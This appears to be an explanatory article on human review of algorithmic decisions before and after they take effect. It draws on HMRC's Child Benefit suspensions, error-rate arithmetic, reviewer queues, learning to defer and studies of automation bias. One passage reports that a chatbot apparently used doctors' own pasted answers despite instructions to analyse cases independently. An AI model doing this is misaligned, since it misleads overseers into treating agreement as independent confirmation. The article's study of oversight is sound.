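# Human review of algorithmic decisions before and after they take effect

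## The two points at which a person can check an algorithm's decision

Human review of algorithmic decisions means that a person confirms or corrects a computer system's decision about someone else, such as stopping a benefit, refusing a treatment or removing a post. The system may be a large trained model or a handful of fixed rules, and "algorithm" here means either. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, covers both.

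A person can check an algorithm's decision before or after it takes effect. In forward review, the decision takes effect only once someone has checked and accepted it. In backward review, the decision takes effect first and someone checks it later through an audit, an appeal or an inquiry. Human validation is the general name for both. The difference matters most to the person the decision is about, because under backward review a mistake affects them until someone finds it.

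### One decision on a time line

The system turns data into an output, usually a score, a category or a flag. The organisation treats that output as a recommendation or as a decision, and at some point the decision takes effect, for example when a payment stops or a post disappears. If the decision was wrong, the organisation can correct it only if someone notices the error, and it may then change the algorithm too.

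In 2025 and 2026, Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), used travel data to check claims for Child Benefit, which goes to around 6.9 million families. It matched Home Office records of air travel against its list of claimants to find people who seemed to have been out of the UK for more than 12 weeks. In a 2024 pilot, HMRC had also looked early on at the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, which handles tax on wages and so gives a clue to who still works in Britain. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud*, HMRC dropped that check for the rollout that began in August 2025, and by October it had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had confirmed 59% of those claims as eligible.

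Some of the trouble came from gaps in the data. The problem first came to light in Northern Ireland, according to the BBC's *HMRC to review suspending 23,500 child benefit payments*, where families had flown out of Belfast, flown back to Dublin and driven home across a border without routine passport checks. The government therefore had no record of their return.

Problems began to surface in mid-October as calls from claimants rose. HMRC then corrected individual cases, reinstating some payments automatically and letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone. It changed the process too, bringing back the PAYE check. The National Audit Office reports that when HMRC relaunched the scheme in March 2026, it also gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before suspending payments.

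Correcting a case is separate from changing the process. A family that has been cut off still needs its money restored after the matching rule is improved, and restoring the money does not change the rule. Backdating a payment, as HMRC did for one claimant in the BBC's story, does not undo the weeks the claimant went without it.

Forward review happens after the algorithm produces an output but before that output takes effect. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on a model for allocating humanitarian aid, states as a rule that the system may queue households for people to look at but may not reject anyone on its own. Backward review starts once the effect has begun. In its purest form, officials look at a case only if somebody objects. *How AI Can Learn From the Law*, a journal article from the business school INSEAD, proposes something close to this, in which human experts would hear appeals from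 algorithmic judgments and so would see only a limited number of cases.

### Vetoes, holds and provisional decisions

Several common arrangements fall between those two, and a good way to tell them apart is by what happens if the reviewer does nothing.

On a well-known scale of automation published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. This is one step among several on the scale, but Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that it changes the person's role in kind, because the decision now takes effect unless someone stops it, rather than waiting for someone to approve it. If every reviewer in an office were off sick for a week, proposed payment suspensions would pile up without taking effect under required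 approval, but would all go through under a veto window.

Baum and Laux class a review with real-time supervision if the person can intervene before any of the decisions takes effect, however long the review takes. This includes the case where an office keeps back a day's decisions and releases them only after someone has gone through the batch.

A hold is a rule that suspends a decision's consequences until review is finished. When an appeal triggers a hold, people who appeal get a review before the decision takes effect. For example, an office may have decided to end a person's benefits and sent the letter, but the payments continue until somebody has heard the case. Holds help claimants only when the decision would take something away. When the decision would grant a first payment, a hold delays money the person may need that week.

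A provisional decision takes effect at once and lapses unless a person confirms it, as when a platform hides a post until a moderator has reviewed it. The amount of harm depends on how soon the moderator reviews the post and whether the effect can be reversed. HMRC's month of notice lets the claimant, rather than an official, stop the suspension, but it protects only people who open the letter and can find the papers.

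### In the loop, on the loop, ex ante, ex post

"Forward" and "backward" are not settled terms. People usually describe human oversight in terms of a loop, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a common version. A person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. When nobody oversees the process, people are "off" or "out of" the loop. In this scheme, a forward reviewer is in the loop, and a person with a veto window is on the loop. Among backward reviewers, an auditor of overall results is over the loop, but an appeal officer fits none of the labels well.

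Writers also draw the line between "in the loop" and "on the loop" differently. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone involved in a particular algorithmic decision as in the loop, including people whom others would describe as on the loop. They add that their own definition is misleading, because people also choose the training data, frame the question and evaluate the results, even where no one touches the individual case. Baum and Laux use a causal test, under which a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without them, and on the loop if it produces one by default but they can prevent, change or override it. They also recognise an "asynchronous" form of being on the loop, in which someone later goes through logs or audits and adjusts how the system will behave in future. Backward review is broader, since an appeal can also reverse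 an individual decision and recover any arrears.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adopts these terms in a study of tutors who read chats between students and an AI system and give feedback on its answers, an everyday example of backward review. According to the paper, someone who routinely approves every output provides no oversight. Approving outputs without examining them is commonly called rubber-stamping, and because it can happen wherever a person is in the loop, that person's presence does not show that the outputs were reviewed.

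In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) sort human review into layers instead. A radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report on one patient belongs to the real-time layer. A designer who watches for declining performance over many cases, and eventually retrains the system, belongs to the systemic layer. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining belongs to a third layer. One hospital can have all three at once. Another term, after-action review, comes from the armed forces, some of which use the method to assess people's performance. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues adapted it to assess AI agents in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*.

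The terms "ex ante" and "ex post" cause more confusion than the "loop" terms do. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) uses "ex-ante" for making sure that the AI is programmed correctly, and "ex-post" for a person's review of either a suggestion before anyone acts on it or a decision on appeal. Review before a decision takes effect is therefore ex-post in this paper, though a reader might expect it to be ex ante. The EDPS also keeps "ex-ante" for work before deployment, but it calls the stage at which a person can still intervene before the output takes effect "real-time oversight". Anyone who reads "ex-post review" in a policy has to check which event the review comes after.

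| When the person acts | Loop terms | Gaudeul and colleagues | EDPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the system goes into use | over the loop, when setting objectives | ex-ante | ex-ante |
| After the output, before the effect (forward review) | in the loop; on the loop for a veto | ex-post | real-time |
| After the effect (backward review) | over the loop, or asynchronous on the loop | ex-post | retrospective, for checks on samples |

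### What the review is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved in an algorithmic decision, including slowing the machine down and preserving jobs. Arguments about when that person should review the decision mostly concern three purposes: reducing errors, making someone answerable for the result, and giving the person affected a hearing.

Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse people of fraud and begin garnishing their wages with no human involvement. A later audit found an error rate of 93%. When a human reviewer took part, 44% of the fraud allegations were still wrong, a very poor result for a safeguard. The lower rate suggests that reviewers helped, although the cases they handled may have differed from the rest to begin with.

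A reviewer can fairly be held answerable for a decision only if they have the power, information, judgement and time to decide otherwise. A reviewer without these takes the blame for a system that other people designed and bought. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

A hearing gives the affected person reasons and a chance to answer them. Some writers hold that a decision by machine alone treats a person as an object, and that having a human decide is a mark of respect in itself. Crootof and colleagues find a weaker version easier to accept, in which the human matters because he or she considers the particular circumstances or lets the person contest the result.

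A review that serves one purpose may not serve another. An official who checks a file before a suspension may prevent a mistake without speaking to the claimant. Checking a sample of past decisions can show how often the algorithm errs, but the EDPS points out that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed, leaving those people with no immediate route to redress. Appeals give a hearing to the people who file them, but they give a poor estimate of how the algorithm treated everyone else, because people who appeal are not a random selection. Apart from what the law may require, saying that a decision had human review therefore doesn't specify which of these purposes the review was meant to serve.

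### A benefits office with 10,000 proposals a month

In a hypothetical benefits office, an algorithm proposes to suspend 10,000 payments each month, and 5% of the proposals are wrong. That means 500 people would lose money they are entitled to. Under forward review, each person keeps receiving payments until an official approves the suspension. Under backward review, all 10,000 payments stop immediately, and the 500 people affected by mistakes must wait for an appeal or an audit. HMRC's experience suggests that 5% is a low error rate to assume.

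The error rate, *e*, is the share of the algorithm's outputs that are wrong before any review. In this example it is 0.05. A real office would see 10,000 proposals that look much alike, so it would have to estimate *e* by examining a random sample.

The catch rate, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects. If officials spot 300 of the 500 mistaken proposals, *d* is 0.6. They correct a proposal by overriding it, which means replacing the algorithm's output with a different decision. The false override rate, *f*, is the share of correct outputs that they override by mistake. If they override 95 of the 9,500 sound proposals, *f* is 0.01. Even at this low rate, the officials create almost one new mistake for every three they remove. A short formula uses *e*, *d* and *f* to calculate the errors that remain.

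The example leaves out people whose payments should stop but whom the algorithm never flagged. They do not enter the queue, so even a careful reviewer of proposals cannot find them.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion even when other information shows it is wrong. An official shows this bias by looking at a payslip that proves a claimant lives in the country, then approving the suspension anyway because the system proposed it. Automation bias lowers *d*. Gaudeul and colleagues note that research has also documented the opposite habit, algorithm aversion, in which people ignore advice because it comes from a machine. This tends to raise *f*. Rubber-stamping has the same result for the claimant as automation bias, but the official never looks at the payslip.

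The approval rate alone is not enough to distinguish a good reviewer from a bad one. A flawless official in this office would accept 9,500 of the 10,000 proposals, or 95%, and one who examined nothing would accept them all. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Whether they followed it too often depends on how often it was wrong and on which recommendations they did not follow.

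## How review before effect works

In the benefits office, a proposed suspension goes through six steps before a payment stops. The algorithm produces an output, usually with a confidence score. A routing rule picks which cases a person will see. The screen shows the case to an official, who accepts the proposal, changes it or escalates it to someone more senior. The official then records a reason, and the system releases the decision. An error can get through at any step, but the official controls only the decision and the recorded reason.

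### From output to release

A confidence score estimates how likely an output is to be right. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of outputs scored at 90% are right. One way to get a score from a language model is to ask it the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) use this method in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* and warn that high agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. Repeating the question also cannot reveal a gap in the data, such as the return journeys missing from HMRC's travel records.

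The routing rule can send officials every case, only adverse decisions, or only cases with low confidence scores. An office that reviews only adverse decisions never sees mistakes made in someone's favour. If it reviews only cases with low confidence scores, errors made with high confidence take effect without prior review, and these could easily include errors caused by missing data.

Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, describe how to show a reviewer a decision made by a software agent, a program built on a language model that can act by itself. The surrounding software pauses the action, shows a person the agent's proposal and the relevant context, records the answer and resumes. They know of no widely adopted standard for what that context should include. An official who sees only the data the algorithm used can check its reasoning but can't tell whether the data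 are correct. In the Child Benefit case, the useful evidence was the PAYE record, which HMRC had stopped checking.

The buttons on the screen limit what the official can do. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a route planner. The first offers a single route, which the driver can take or ignore. The second offers several routes to choose from. The third asks the driver questions along the way and may end up suggesting the train. The paper favours this kind of back-and-forth because it gives the person more chances to notice a problem, although it also makes the result harder to predict. An official with only "approve" and "reject" buttons is like the driver offered a single route, able to stop a suspension but not to ask for a payslip.

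Disagreeing with an algorithm can also take more work than agreeing. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) discusses RisCanvi, which estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. If an official changes its estimate, a second person has to validate the change. Officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, and the extra step may be one reason.

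The log of reasons should show why the official made each decision, but it may show only that a person or program entered one. Luo and Leon-Garcia tested their prototype with a script that approved every request so that the runs could finish unattended, and they labelled those approvals as automatic. Without the label, the log would have looked much like one from an office where people read every case.

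Problems arise when the time limit for approval expires before an official acts. If the system then suspends the payment anyway, officials only have a window to veto the suspension, even if the office's policy requires their approval. If the proposal lapses instead, the payment continues, including to people who should no longer get it. After a long wait, an official may also approve a decision that was right when the algorithm made it but has since become wrong.

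### The error rate after review

After review, every remaining error is either one that the algorithm made and the official missed, or one that the official introduced. The algorithm gets a share *e* of cases wrong, and officials miss a share 1 − *d* of those. It gets a share 1 − *e* right, and officials wrongly overturn a share *f* of those. Adding the two gives:

**error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f**

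Review helps if this is lower than *e*, the error rate without it. Since e(1 − d) is the same as e − e·d, the condition simplifies to:

**e·d > (1 − e)·f**

In words, officials must remove more errors than they add.

Suppose the officials still catch 60% of errors but wrongly overturn 2% of correct outputs, twice the earlier rate. They miss 200 of the 500 wrong suspensions among the 10,000 proposals and overturn 190 of the 9,500 correct ones. That leaves 390 errors, 110 fewer than without review.

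Now suppose the office improves its algorithm until only 1% of proposals are wrong. The officials are as accurate as before, but they have only 100 errors to find. They catch 60, miss 40 and wrongly overturn 198 of the 9,900 correct proposals. The office ends up with 238 errors, compared with 100 if it had no review.

| Algorithm's error rate | Errors before review | Missed | Added by officials | Errors after review |
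|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 190 | 390 |
| 3.2% | 323 | 129 | 194 | 323 |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 198 | 238 |

The break-even error rate is *e* = f/(d + f), which is about 3.2% for these officials. Below that rate, they do more harm than good if all errors count equally. The errors may not count equally, because a missed error stops money that someone is entitled to, while a false override keeps paying someone who is not. At an error rate of 1%, the officials prevent 60 wrongful suspensions but cause 198 wrongful payments. The review is still worth having if the office considers a wrongful suspension more than 3.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

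In the formula, *d* must also be the catch rate for errors the algorithm really makes. An office might measure it with seeded errors, which are known mistakes that a manager places among real cases, but these may be easier to spot than real errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) raises this problem for AI systems that write and test software. It proposes dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on seeded ones. A ratio above 1 means the checker and builder tend to fail on the same cases. If the officials miss 40% of seeded errors and the ratio is 1.5, they miss 60% of the real ones. With an error rate of 5%, review would then reduce 500 errors only to 490.

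### Staffing the queue

Reading 10,000 cases a month at 15 minutes each takes 2,500 hours. If each official can spend 125 hours a month on cases, the office needs 20 officials.

With 16 officials, the office can read 8,000 cases a month, so the backlog grows by 2,000 a month. After half a year, 12,000 cases are waiting and a new one takes about six weeks to reach the front. Even 20 officials would not keep the queue empty, because cases arrive unevenly and the office cannot save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one. Total waiting time also grows faster than the queue. In a simple version of the model that Saketos and colleagues use, where reviewers finish one case per period, clearing 10 cases involves 55 periods of waiting in total, and clearing 20 involves 210.

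The 16 officials could review every case by spending 12 minutes on each, but hurried reviewers may rely more on the algorithm. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, time pressure raised the weight of the AI's advice in their final answers from 0.41 to 0.48 and lowered the weight of their own first assessment from 0.57 to 0.50. Luo and Leon-Garcia also warn that review gets worse when approval requests are too frequent or too rushed.

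Alternatively, the officials could keep spending 15 minutes on each case and let 2,000 randomly chosen suspensions take effect without review. At the original error rate of 5%, those 2,000 contain about 100 errors. Another 312 remain among the 8,000 that the officials read, for a total of 412. Hurrying through all 10,000 would leave fewer errors only if the catch rate stayed above about 56%, a drop of less than about four percentage points, assuming that the false override rate does not change.

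Some offices may abandon review altogether. Ghanem expects this where software works in seconds, because human approval becomes a bottleneck and people remove it.

### Sending only some cases to a person

Skipping cases at random ignores what the office knows about them. The improved algorithm makes 100 errors in 10,000 proposals. If the 1,000 proposals with the lowest confidence scores contain 60 of those errors, their error rate is 6%, well above the break-even point. Officials who read only these cases catch 36 errors and add about 19. That leaves about 83 errors, compared with 100 without review and 238 if the same officials read everything. It also takes 250 hours instead of 2,500. The other 40 errors, in proposals with higher confidence scores, take effect without anyone checking them first.

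Saketos and colleagues model a system that sends a case to a person when the expected loss from an error is greater than the loss from adding one more case to the queue. Suppose a wrong decision causes a loss of 100 and an extra review causes a loss of 10, including the delay to others. The system should then send every case it has less than a 90% chance of getting right. If a backlog raises the loss from an extra review to 30, the threshold drops to 70%. A case with an 80% chance of being right would go to a person in a quiet week but take effect unreviewed in a busy one. When the queue is full, the system cannot send any cases. This may be efficient, but a claimant could reasonably object that whether a human looked at their case depended on how many other people were in the queue.

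Routing by confidence also makes it hard to tell whether the routing works, because the system gets the right answer only for cases that a person reviews. If early results make a certain confidence level look safer than it is, the system stops sending those cases for review and the mistake goes uncorrected. To prevent this, Saketos and colleagues' algorithm uses a deliberately low estimate of its own accuracy at each level until enough reviews have come back. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, and found that taking the queue into account was essential when the experts could not keep up. Their model assumes that the experts are always right (in the terms used here, *d* is 100% and *f* is zero), which no real office should count on.

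A method called learning to defer drops that assumption. Saketos and colleagues trace it to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Developers train the system to compare the model with the person instead of setting a threshold on the model's confidence. The training data must include people's decisions in past cases as well as the right answers. One part of the system makes predictions, and another assigns each case to the model or the person. Training penalises the system for the model's mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it hands over, often with an added penalty on each handover for the person's time. Without that added penalty, the best rule is to hand over a case whenever the person is more likely than the model to get it right.

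For example, the algorithm may have an 80% chance of being right on each of two claims, one that depends on a border crossing and one that depends on foreign tax records. Local officials judge the border claim correctly 95% of the time, but the tax claim only 60% of the time. A confidence threshold treats the two claims alike, whereas a system that learns to defer sends only the border claim to an official. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) identifies this as the difference between deferring and abstaining. A system that abstains needs to estimate only its own reliability, while one that defers also needs a model of the official.

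That makes the method more useful when reviewers have different strengths. According to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), simple scores can fail when the experts are specialised or when new cases differ from the old ones. But a model of a person can also go out of date, because officials get tired, gain experience and change jobs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) is about experts who change in this way. A benefits office would also need records of what its officials decided without help, which it may not have if they have always seen the algorithm's recommendation first.

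### Judging before or after seeing the recommendation

People who have seen an answer tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. It affects shoppers as well as professionals. *First Impressions* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI summaries influenced people's ratings more when they came before other customers' reviews than after them. Ghanem argues that a reviewer who reads the machine's decision before forming a view is no longer independent of it. The obvious remedy is to ask for the reviewer's judgement before showing the machine's decision.

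Agudo and colleagues asked 150 people in Spain to read witness statements and judge how likely three defendants were to be guilty. A fictitious AI system also assessed each case, and it was wrong about the last one. In that case, 66% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. The first group then saw the AI's answer and had to confirm or change their own. Only 43% were then right, not significantly more than the 34% in the other group after the same task. In a second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, judging first again produced better judgements, but the advantage again disappeared once people had seen the AI's wrong answers.

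Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found almost the opposite problem. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's results from the start, and the other eight recorded their own diagnoses first. Those eight changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's results, even though the AI was more accurate than they were overall.

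Expertise may explain some of the difference, since the radiologists were doing their own job and the Spanish participants were not. The screens may also explain some of it, because Agudo and colleagues asked people to confirm or change the AI's answer, whereas the radiologists could revise their own. Even so, only 10 of the 74 Spanish participants who had judged first accepted the wrong answer outright, while 32 chose a "medium" probability of guilt. An office that asks for a first judgement could keep it on the screen as the starting point, and ask somebody else to look when it disagrees with the algorithm. Agudo and colleagues also recommend that a third party settle such disagreements.

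Judging first may also lead reviewers to override the algorithm more often when it is right. On findings that radiologists usually agree about, participants who saw the AI's results from the start were right in 62% of the cases the AI got wrong (the catch rate) and wrong in 4% of the cases it got right (the false override rate). For those who judged first, the figures were 66% and 6%. Taken at face value, judging first catches four more of every 100 errors but wrongly overrides two more of every 100 correct outputs. Correct outputs are usually much more common than errors, and at these rates judging first would reduce the total number of errors only if the algorithm were wrong more than a third of the time. With 19 participants, these differences could be due to chance, but they show that a higher catch rate is not enough to justify having reviewers judge first.

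A trial with a stronger AI system fits this pattern. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, compared with 75% for doctors using conventional resources. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant overall, but doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI alone did about as well as either group, so relying on it was unlikely to lower the doctors' scores much.

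The trial also found a problem with using a chatbot for a second opinion. The doctors who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the transcripts suggested that the AI used those answers despite instructions to analyse the case independently. If so, agreement between the doctor and the AI would be weaker evidence than it seemed that the answer was right. To get a separate opinion, the office should have the system answer before it receives the official's answer.

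Time seems to be a smaller obstacle. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in either order. The doctors who went first took about a minute longer per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. Professional pride may matter more. According to *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, doctors tend to compare advice that arrives late with what they have already decided, and senior experts in particular may feel threatened if it contradicts them.

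### Giving advice only in some cases

Another option is to show the algorithm's recommendation only when it is likely to help. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, asked 1,096 online workers to estimate the risk that defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. Everyone first made an estimate unaided. Some then always saw the algorithm's estimate, while others saw it only when a second model predicted it would be more accurate than their own, which happened in 37% of cases.

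On a scale where 1 is perfect, people who got no advice scored 0.719, those who always got it scored 0.770, and those who got it selectively scored 0.781. The gain over constant advice is small but statistically significant. Choosing the right cases mattered, since people who got advice at random times scored only 0.755. If the second model had always correctly predicted when the algorithm was closer to the truth, the score would have been 0.825, above the algorithm's score of about 0.80.

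People also took advice more seriously when they got it less often. When their estimate differed from the algorithm's, those who got selective advice adopted the algorithm's figure 74% of the time, compared with 31% for those who always got advice. Constant advice also seems to have changed how people made their own estimates. The algorithm never predicted a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost never did either. People without advice predicted zero about a tenth of the time, and those predictions were more accurate than their others.

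McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, came to a similar conclusion from an online experiment in which each person made 25 hiring decisions. The best algorithm they tried was designed on the assumption that people would follow it only when unsure. People who used it did better than both people without help and the best algorithm alone.

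The method Noti and Chen tested would not save the benefits office any of the 2,500 hours, because an official has to judge every case before the system can determine whether its advice would help. Learning to defer does save staff time, because some cases never reach a person. A better average score can also hide a change in which people the errors affect. When advice was selective rather than constant, people rated 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, down from 38%, but they rated 51% of those who broke their terms as low risk, up from 42%.

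## Whether reviewers catch errors before they take effect

The share of errors that reviewers catch varies widely between studies. When an AI system made a wrong suggestion about a mammogram, inexperienced radiologists corrected it only about a fifth of the time. But child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a risk score when a software fault had distorted it. Much of the variation comes from differences in what reviewers could see besides the algorithm's output, and some from differences in what the researchers counted.

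### Agreement is easier to measure than correctness

An agency's records show how often its staff accept an algorithm's output. To find out whether the staff were right to accept it, researchers need separate evidence, such as a biopsy result or a record of whether a defendant later appeared in court.

Officials who use RisCanvi, the Catalan tool for predicting reoffending, disagree with 3.2% of its ratings. Agudo and colleagues report that only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend, a figure the officials probably don't know. These two figures don't show what share of the tool's errors the officials catch. The 3.2% covers every rating, including the low ones. A high rating is also an estimate of probability, so one prisoner who doesn't reoffend does not prove it wrong.

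A reviewer who gives the same wrong answer as the algorithm might have given it anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee doctors reading breast images, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias, although some of those trainees would probably have made the same mistake without the AI.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared how often doctors made the same wrong diagnosis as an AI assistant when they could and could not see its suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The assistant listened to all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same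 diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened without the assistant. The 17-point difference may be over-reliance, but with so few doctors it was not statistically significant.

Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors who could see its suggestions included the right diagnosis in their list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations, compared with 62.3% for doctors working alone. The cases were deliberately hard, and the doctors working alone could not look anything up. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker.

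Experiments that test only wrong advice miss the benefit of following correct advice. In the first of Agudo and colleagues' experiments with witness statements, the AI was right about two of the three defendants. Among people who saw its answer before judging, 63% got both of those cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. The first group's willingness to follow the AI helped them in these two cases but hurt them in the third, where the AI was wrong.

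### Fair and discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

Gaudeul and colleagues, working with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would resist an AI system that discriminated. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, which stood in for work. They also received a small loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, which stood in for borrowing.

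The researchers trained models on the results to predict which applicants would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. Of these, 460 had no AI, 474 saw the fair system's recommendations and 477 saw the generic system's. The screen showed how each characteristic counted for or against an applicant. The researchers also warned people using the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Each professional's pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

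The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair system than the discriminatory one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the two applicants' overall grades were two steps apart, they picked the one with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of the professionals would have earned more by always following the AI, but they earned no more than the people who had no AI. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

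The recommendations nevertheless changed who got chosen. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. Those with the fair system no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. Those with the generic system discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices to the same degree in all three groups. Those with the generic system often overrode it, but not especially when its recommendations were discriminatory, so some of the discrimination remained in their choices.

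A high override rate is therefore not evidence that reviewers are catching errors. If an official overturns right and wrong outputs at the same rate, *d* equals *f*, and under the break-even condition review reduces errors only when more than half the outputs are wrong.

What counted as an error in this experiment also depended on the goal. The generic system predicted more accurately (about 91% to 92%) than the fair one (84.5%), although the researchers did not check either on a separate set of applicants. Someone paid by results therefore had a reason to follow the generic system, while someone trying to avoid discrimination had a reason not to.

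Interviews and workshops with 13 of the professionals suggest that many would side with their employer in this conflict. They saw their role as representing the company's point of view, did not want to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The interview and workshop group was small and made up of volunteers, and the experiment involved only a few euros and applicants who had done some arithmetic, so a real hiring manager might behave differently.

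### Doctors who receive wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
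|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The false override rate is 100% minus the middle column, so it was about 20% for the inexperienced group and 18% for the very experienced. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists would be more accurate than the AI only if more than half its suggestions were wrong. The very experienced would be more accurate if more than about 28% were wrong. In this test 30% were wrong, so they were only slightly more accurate than the AI.

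*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, warns against applying these figures directly to practice because the system was simulated. The mammogram study also compared wrong suggestions only with right ones, and no one read the mammograms without a suggestion. The drop from 82.3% to 45.5% therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice. Some of the 12 images may also have been harder to read.

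A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did compare readings with and without AI. Nine readers examined the same 20 brain scans both ways, looking for bulges in blood vessels. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable when working alone, but only 7 of 30 after seeing the alarm. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience protected readers fully in this study but only partly in the mammography one, though 30 readings per group is too few to tell how general the protection is.

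Another widely cited figure comes from a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans with and without AI. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability for failures of AI oversight, reports that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors the clinicians made with AI help. That percentage is a share of the clinicians' errors, not the share of the AI's mistakes that they followed. Suppose a group makes 100 errors without AI and 60 with it, and automation bias causes 27 of the 60. The bias then accounts for 45% of the errors made with AI, even though the group makes 40 fewer errors overall.

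### Doctors using language models

More recent trials have used chatbots, which give their reasons in fluent prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

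Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. Only half the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably nearer 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. The doctors had taken a course and were free to ignore the chatbot, but flawed recommendations still lowered their scores.

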